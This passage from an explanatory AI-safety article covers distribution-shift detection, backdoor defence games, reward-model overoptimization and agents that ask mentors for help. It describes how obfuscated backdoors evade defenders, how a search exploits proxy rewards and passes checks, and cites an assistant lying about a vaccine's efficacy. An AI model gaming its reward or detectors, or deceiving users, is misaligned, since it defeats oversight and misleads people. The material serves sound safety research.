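One of their testers compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input variables. It computes every moment up to some degree k for the test examples and rejects the set if any differs too much from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and classifies each input by the polynomial's sign.

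Matching moments are enough because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution must also nearly agree on the test distribution. The method works for concepts that lie between two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution, one never above the concept and the other never below it.

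If each molecule's velocity is one example and the training distribution is still nitrogen at 281 K, the mean squared velocity along each axis is about 83,000 m²/s² in training. In the two opposed beams, it is 250,000 m²/s² along one axis and 0 along the others, so moments of degree 2 are enough to reject the beams.

With the six matched beams, the average squared velocity is 83,000 along every axis, as in still gas. All the moments of degree 3 also match, as does the average fourth power of velocity along each axis. The first difference is in the average of v_x²v_y², the product of the squared velocities along two different axes. This is about 7 billion in still gas but zero in the six beams, because every molecule in them moves along only one axis. A tester of degree 4 would therefore reject the six beams even if nobody had anticipated them.

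The number of moments of degree 4 or lower grows quickly with the number of variables, from 34 for 3 variables to about 42 billion for 1,000. Klivans and colleagues found faster testers for *halfspaces*, rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, as a linear probe does. But their proofs assume that the training inputs follow a simple distribution such as a bell curve, which a network's activations may not follow.

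For some concepts, no tester can be practical. A concept defined on d yes-or-no features is *monotone* if adding a feature never changes the answer from "yes" to "no". For large d, testable learning of monotone concepts takes at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples, far more than ordinary learning needs. That bound is about a trillion examples when d is 1,000.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

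These guarantees assume that a single rule from the allowed set is right about both the training and the test examples. When none is, the error bounds contain an extra term:

λ = the lowest value, over all allowed rules, of (training error + test error)

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard form of the bound:

test error ≤ training error + λ + discrepancy

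The discrepancy is the largest increase in a classifier's disagreement with any allowed rule from the training inputs to the test inputs. Anyone with enough unlabelled examples can estimate it, though the computation may be slow. But λ depends on the test labels, so in general nobody can estimate it without them.

In the earlier example of a social network that broadens its definition of hate speech, suppose the correct label changes for 6% of posts. A classifier that was perfect under the old definition now has an error rate of 6%. On each affected post, any rule is wrong under either the old label or the new one, so its training and test errors add up to at least 6%, and λ is therefore at least 0.06. The posts have the same distribution as before, so the discrepancy is zero and completeness requires a tester to accept.

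The bound still holds, because it does not guarantee an error below λ. The moment-matching tester has an even weaker guarantee, 32λ + ε. Once λ reaches about 3%, this exceeds 100% and no longer limits the error.

Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, using a pair of worlds much like the two towns. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, but in one, every test label is the opposite of what one would infer from the training labels. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. They call this a contrived case in which any meaningful learning should be hopeless. That is fair, and λ may well be close to zero for a dog in a raincoat, but it is harder to assume that λ is small when people's use of a word is changing or has never been settled.

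Stavropoulos shows how to remove the training error from the bound by training the classifier towards a different goal, but λ remains.

A modest number of new labels would reveal a change like this one. If 6% of verdicts have changed, a random sample of 49 posts has a 95% chance of including at least one post whose verdict changed. If only 1 verdict in 1,000 has changed, the sample needs about 3,000 posts for the same chance.

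### Detecting a planted exception

ARC has studied a related problem, in which someone alters a function so that it gives the wrong answer on a particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define it as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known set.
2. A random draw from the distribution picks the trigger, x*.
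3. The attacker chooses another function, f*, from the same set. It must differ from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it freely, f and f* would be interchangeable, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the set of functions. To do so, the defender learns a replacement function from about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labelled by the suspect function. At least four in five samples of this size contain none of the altered inputs, so the replacement usually predicts the original function's answer. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most replacements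 disagree with the suspect function's answer on the given input. With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, each replacement learns from about 200,000 inputs, and the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time.

The same strategy could in principle check a concept mapping, with the human concept as f and the mapping as f*. It would need no human labels, since the mapping labels the samples. But the guarantee holds only if the human concept belongs to a small enough set of functions and the bad state is a random draw from the familiar distribution, so it doesn't cover states that arise because the world has changed.

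The strategy also takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any set of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also show that no efficient defence exists for the much larger set of all reasonably small logic circuits, under two cryptographic assumptions. The attacker scrambles the circuit so that nobody can tell how it works, and makes its outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The defender then can't tell whether the answer stored for the trigger is the original one or its opposite.

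Inspecting the mechanism can be much faster than learning a replacement. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an endpoint. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches a given endpoint 20 questions deep, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most 0.1% of inputs go that deep. If an attacker changes the answer on at most one input in a trillion, those inputs (the triggers) must reach an endpoint about 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to go that deep in the original. The defender can therefore count the questions the tree answers for each input and raise an alarm if there are too many.

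This is a small working example of mechanistic anomaly detection, but the same approach can fail on other functions. Thomas Read found an altered logic formula that defeats a natural check, which is to look for a step that receives an unusual combination of values. The formula gives the wrong answer on a single input, although every combination of values at every step occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition, so a detector may need to find the right description of a mechanism before it can detect anything unusual.

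### Which results rest on unproved assumptions

Some of these negative results are about how much information the data contain, so faster algorithms can't overturn them. Others assume that certain problems are hard to compute. This distinction has mattered more since October 2026, when AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states the hypothesis as follows: for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), ignoring factors that grow much more slowly.

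| Negative result | What it assumes about computation |
|---|---|
| The two-towns argument | Nothing |
| Limits on learning OOD detection | Nothing |
| The √(d/n) limit on learning with rejection | Nothing |
| The number of examples needed for monotone concepts | Nothing |
| The dependence on λ | Nothing |
| No efficient testable learning of halfspaces for arbitrary training distributions | No efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas |
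| No efficient backdoor defence for small circuits | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

None of them assumes ETH. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and *indistinguishability obfuscation* is the kind of scrambling the attacker uses. Refuting ETH doesn't by itself disprove either cryptographic assumption. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would refute ETH, but with 10,000 variables it would still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps. But both assumptions are unproved and could also fail. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that the refutations make unconditional results more important.

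The result about halfspaces comes from *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They prove that, if the training distribution can be anything, a learner that rejects whole test sets can be efficiently converted into one that rejects individual inputs. Rejecting individual inputs was already known to be at least as hard as learning *DNF formulas*, which are lists of alternatives such as "(a and b) or (c and d)". Nobody has found an efficient way to learn DNF formulas.

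They also found that the difficulty can be avoided by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. It can then learn halfspaces efficiently and reject the individual inputs it is unsure of. It uses the extra labels to locate the boundary precisely, then accepts only inputs clearly on one side. The extra labels make the computation easier, but they don't reveal λ, because people provide them before the test set arrives. The method still assumes that the same halfspace is right for both the training and test sets.

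### Detectors that need detectors

A learned detector is itself a mapping, from a state to "valid" or "suspect", and has its own validity region. Engineers could train a second detector to flag states on which the first is unreliable, then a third to check the second. But the whole stack is still one procedure that works from the same data, so it gives the same answer in both towns. Conformal coverage doesn't end the regress either, because it requires new cases to be exchangeable with old ones, and something would have to check that assumption.

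The regress is harmless when a detector's mistakes on new states are all false alarms. The rule that accepts only readings within 5 K of a trusted tank works this way, provided its assumption about distance is right. It rejects a tank at 900 K because no trusted tank has a reading that close, so no second detector is needed to identify the tank as new. However, someone has to check many good tanks by hand.

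It is also harmless when people regularly label a random sample of the states the AI currently encounters. If conditions change in a way that defeats both the mapping and its detector, the sample comes from the changed conditions and will include some of the failures, though it can easily miss a rare one, as the 3,000 posts show. An AI that is allowed to ask for help can collect such labels while it acts.

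The danger is greatest when the detector learned from the same examples and features as the mapping, for example when both use only a tank's density and mean energy. Christiano and colleagues have a similar worry about AI systems that behave well only in training. They call defences that rely on learning "unsatisfying" in that case, because a similar learning process produced the problem.

Random samples end the regress only if people can judge the sampled states, and they can't when it is unsettled whether the concept applies to them.

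## What changes when the AI's own actions choose the states it meets?

AUROC and most other measures of a detector are averages over states that occur for reasons unrelated to the concept mapping's reading. An AI that plans with the mapping influences which states occur by predicting the outcomes of many possible plans, applying the mapping to each outcome, and carrying out the plan with the best reading. The mapping's rare mistakes then matter much more, because some of them make a bad outcome look like the best one available.

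Suppose that 1 plan in 1,000 leads to an invalid state that the detector misses. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 0.1% chance of picking a bad one. A search over 1,000 independent plans contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the mapping wrongly gives that state a higher reading than any valid plan can reach, the search selects it. The detector hasn't changed, but the chance of a missed failure is now more than 600 times as high. With 10,000 plans, the chance exceeds 99.99%. To keep it below 1% with 1,000 plans, the detector could miss only about 1 plan in 100,000.

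A search avoids invalid states whose readings are too low, so it doesn't favour every mistake. Real plans also resemble one another, so 1,000 of them may offer fewer than 1,000 separate chances of a mistake. But a search that moves step by step toward higher readings, instead of sampling plans at random, can reach states far rarer than 1 in 1,000.

The gas example shows how the best plan can produce a state in which the mapping is invalid. Suppose an AI has to bring a tank of very cold nitrogen to a reading of 281 K using as little energy as possible. Ordinary nitrogen at that temperature stores 5kT/2 per molecule, two fifths of it in rotation. Two opposed beams without rotation give the same reading for 3kT/2, which is 40% less. A search for the lowest-energy plan will therefore favour beams, which few people would make for any other reason. If the detector compares the temperatures along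 the three axes, the search can switch to six matched beams, which take no more energy and pass the check.

### Reward models under pressure

Most of the evidence on how learned mappings hold up against a search comes from *reward models*. These are networks that learn to predict human approval from comparisons in which a person marks the better of two responses. The network gives the responses scores r₁ and r₂ and learns to make

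P(the person prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

match the person's choices. The score is a reading of how much people would approve. Engineers can then sample n responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score, which they call *best-of-n* sampling. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to make high-scoring responses more likely.

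In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as the search for high-scoring responses intensifies. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on most of those labels. As they selected more strongly for high proxy scores, the proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose at first and then fell. They call this *overoptimization*.

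They measured the strength of the search by the *KL divergence*, K, which is zero if the search leaves the distribution of responses unchanged and grows as it concentrates on responses the original model would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling, with natural logarithms,

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing among 1,000 responses gives a K of about 5.9 and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10. Writing d for √K, they found that the gold score followed

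R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so a search with four times the K of the peak would lose everything it had gained. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. A response with a proxy score 4 points above average then has an expected gold score only 2 points above average, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise has some other form or that something besides noise is involved. A plausible explanation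 is that the search leaves the proxy's validity region and reaches responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score. Penalising the language model for a high K had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Penalising disagreement

If several reward models give a response different scores, engineers can lower its combined score. The table compares three ways of combining scores, using invented scores from five models.

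| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

The mean favours B over A because of one model's high score, while the two cautious rules favour A. If all five models overrate a bad response, C, every rule selects it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules using a gold model in place of human raters. In some tests they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree about that much. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles of five raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no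 overoptimization, but the mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two reward models built on different pretrained models picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

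This diversity helped on a summarisation task. A larger reward model scored responses chosen by a single reward model above the starting model's responses 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and 90% for ensembles whose members didn't.

Still, every member had some of the same faults. In the data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but too little far from the training data, which is where the search leads the assistant.

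*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that, as an ensemble of reward models grows, the language model trained against it approaches the one that would be best for the average reward model. Averaging removes errors that are independent between members but leaves any bias they share.

### Recent work on uncertainty penalties

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three ways of combining scores approximate one formula:

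cautious score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is very small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β), so the table's last column corresponds to β = 1. The exact formula gives response B a score of 1.2, while the bell-curve approximation gives −1.5, which is lower than any of the five models' scores.

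Estimating the variance from only five models also gives a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because estimates of the finer details would be even worse. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they stress that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. For response C the variance is zero, so the penalty does not lower its score.

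A distance-based penalty could catch some mistakes that reward models share. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward when a response's internal features are far from those of the starting model's responses, using a measure much like Mahalanobis distance. This penalty would still apply if five reward models were all overconfident. But it would also lower the reward for a good response of a new kind, just as a familiarity detector flags still nitrogen at 900 K.

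### How much search the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how hard engineers should search given the number of comparisons, M, that people have made. In their model, each possible response has a reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain from any method is at most

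σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The part involving M arises because comparisons give no information about a response that appears in none of them, so choosing such a response gains nothing on average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), searching harder can't raise this limit and may make the result worse.

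With p = 1, the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Making 500 times as many comparisons raises the limit by only about 37%.

The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing among up to 8,192 responses. Without label noise, the best gold score grew linearly with √(log M), with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The proof assumes that rewards are independent, but real reward models can learn something about responses that nobody has compared.

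A related theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI agent with a fixed, slightly wrong goal tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This is similar to stopping a search near the peak of the gold score, and engineers still have to find that peak.

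### Learning to say "I don't know"

An agent could stop and ask when it reaches a state where its mapping may not hold, instead of limiting every search. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and colleagues, 2011) defines a kind of learning for this purpose, called KWIK. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know" and then see the correct answer. It can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

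Suppose a nitrogen tank has eight valves, and exactly one of them, when open, creates opposed beams and makes the temperature reading invalid. The learner can see which valves are open but doesn't know which one causes this. It starts with eight candidate rules, one for each valve.

In the first tank, valves 1, 2 and 3 are open. Three rules imply that the reading is invalid and five imply that it's valid, so the learner outputs "I don't know". A person tests the tank and finds that the reading is valid, which eliminates the three rules that implied otherwise. In the next tank, valves 1 and 2 are open. The five remaining rules all imply that the reading is valid, so the learner answers "valid".

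Every "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the learner can say it at most seven times. It makes no mistakes, however the tanks are chosen. That matters when an agent's own actions determine which tanks it sees, because new cases may not resemble old ones.

A learner that always answered with the majority of the remaining rules would never ask, and it would make at most three mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the rules. But it couldn't tell in advance which of its answers would be wrong. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes one compromise, a version of KWIK that allows a fixed number of wrong answers.

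The guarantee depends on the right rule being among the candidates. If two valves together created the beams, all eight rules could be wrong, and the learner might confidently accept an invalid reading. With a million candidates instead of eight, the learner might also have to ask nearly a million times.

### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies a similar idea to an agent that plans. The agent keeps a list of possible world models and updates the probability of each as it observes the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, then picks the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest. The robot that avoided lava in *Inverse Reward Design* also planned for the worst case, but it was uncertain about the goal instead of the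 world.

Suppose an agent has four models with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%. At 95% pessimism, it considers only the first three. If a bold plan earns 0.9 under two of them and 0.1 under the third, while a modest plan earns 0.4 under all three, the agent chooses the modest plan because its worst case is better. It does so even if the fourth model predicts that the modest plan ends in disaster. At 97% pessimism, it would take that prediction into account.

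A purely pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so this one can also let a mentor act in its place. It does so when the mentor's likely behaviour seems to promise sufficiently more reward than its own pessimistic estimate. Cohen and Hutter prove three results:

- The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.
- The probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.
- For any event in a chosen class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never be the first to cause that event.

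Designers don't have to list the events in advance. An agent with this guarantee would probably not create opposed beams if nobody had done so before, even if its designers had never thought of them. But the guarantee also makes the agent unlikely to be the first to cause harmless and useful events, such as heating nitrogen to 900 K. Once the mentor has caused an event, the guarantee no longer stops the agent from causing it too.

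The proofs assume that the agent's list of world models includes the true one and that a similar list includes the mentor's behaviour. Listing all computable models would make the first assumption nearly harmless, but no one could run the agent in practice. Cohen and Hutter have the mentor demonstrate behaviour rather than veto plans, because a person who would never stumble into a disaster might still not recognise a plan that leads to one.

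### Asking often enough to avoid catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a list of world models. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of these chances. An agent with a 99.9% chance in every round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without such a mistake.

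The first result is that the problem is hopeless in general. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks its mentor for help falls towards zero, in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and sets the safe action in each one independently, so asking about one section gives no information about the others. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them, and the many small risks add up.

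The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's behaviour comes from a set of rules simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The other is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

loss of safety ≤ L × distance between the two inputs

for some constant L. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks at random from time to time. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor took the action it is about to take. Under these assumptions, both the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks fall to zero.

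The extra risk and the share of questions may fall extremely slowly. If n numbers describe each input and there are T rounds, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk is at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of questions at most about T^(−1/(4n+2)). With a million rounds and n = 1, these limits are 1% and 10%. With n = 10, they are 52% and 72%, and the limit on the share of questions would take 10⁴² rounds to fall to 10%. These are worst-case limits, and the agent might do much better in practice, but they guarantee little for inputs as complicated as camera images.

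Local generalization also fails if the input leaves out something that matters. For example, density and mean energy alone don't distinguish the two beams from an ordinary tank at 281 K, so an agent that has already asked about the tank won't ask about the beams.

A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends the approach to agents whose actions permanently change the world. The agent is never reset, but it still learns to earn a high reward while asking for help less and less often.

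### Agents that run past the coin

*Goal misgeneralization* is a practical test case for these ideas. An agent with this problem still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, because it pursues something that merely correlated with the intended goal in training (*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, 2024). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that has learned to schedule meetings in restaurants. When a user should avoid restaurants for health reasons, the assistant lies about how well a vaccine works to get the user to go.

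The CoinRun agents that learned to run right rather than reach the coin have the same problem. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested such an agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins. At any moment, it could ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained on levels of this kind. The researchers compared several signals for deciding when to ask by how often the agent got the coin for a given share of moments spent asking.

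Five signals measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action, for example by the entropy of its action probabilities. Two others used Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. One used the screen image as input, and the other the agent's internal features.

| What decides when to ask | Result compared with asking at random | When the agent asked |
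|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next action | Clearly worse | Mostly at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin |
| Novelty of the screen image | No better | Not reported |
| Novelty of the agent's internal features | About the same | Throughout the level, regardless of the coin |

All the signals worked better than no help, but none worked better than asking at random. Uncertainty about actions was a late signal because the agent usually became unsure only when it reached the wall and the level didn't end. Random questions came earlier, so the mentor could steer the agent before it passed the coin.

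Another advantage of random asking is that a search can't find a plan that avoids it. But an agent that asks 10% of the time acts alone the other 90%. That may be good enough in a game where the mentor has many chances to help, but not where a single action can do irreparable harm.

Trinh and colleagues then checked whether a better strategy existed by training two asking policies directly on levels with moved coins, which engineers normally couldn't do. Both did far better than any other method. The policy that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when one wasn't. The policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when a coin was visible and 13.4% when one wasn't. It seemed to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

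The researchers suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin, because it never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. If so, no detector that relies on the agent's internal features could reveal that the coin has moved. The evidence is indirect, however, because the features came from a single late layer, and an earlier layer might still have represented the coin.

### When to hand over control

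*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later compared 23 methods on a larger benchmark of 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. In each environment, a "novice" agent decides at every step whether to act or to hand control to an expert it never met in training. The score subtracts a penalty for every step the expert takes and is averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

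No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, was again among the strongest methods. Signals based on the novice's action scores clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study. An engineer therefore can't assume a signal that worked in one setting will work in another.

Choosing how readily to ask the expert for help is also difficult when the expert and the new environment aren't available in advance. As a substitute, Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weak novice on a few of the training levels, had the original novice act as the expert, and picked the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The procedure requires a rough estimate of how badly the novice will do in the new environment, and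 the researchers left out environments where they couldn't imitate that drop in performance.

Choosing thresholds in the real test environment closed little of the remaining gap in most cases, but replacing the threshold rules with policies trained in that environment brought large gains in 10 of the 19. In 15 of the 19, these policies did better when they could see the environment directly than when they had only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to act alone apparently doesn't develop a clear internal signal of when it needs help.
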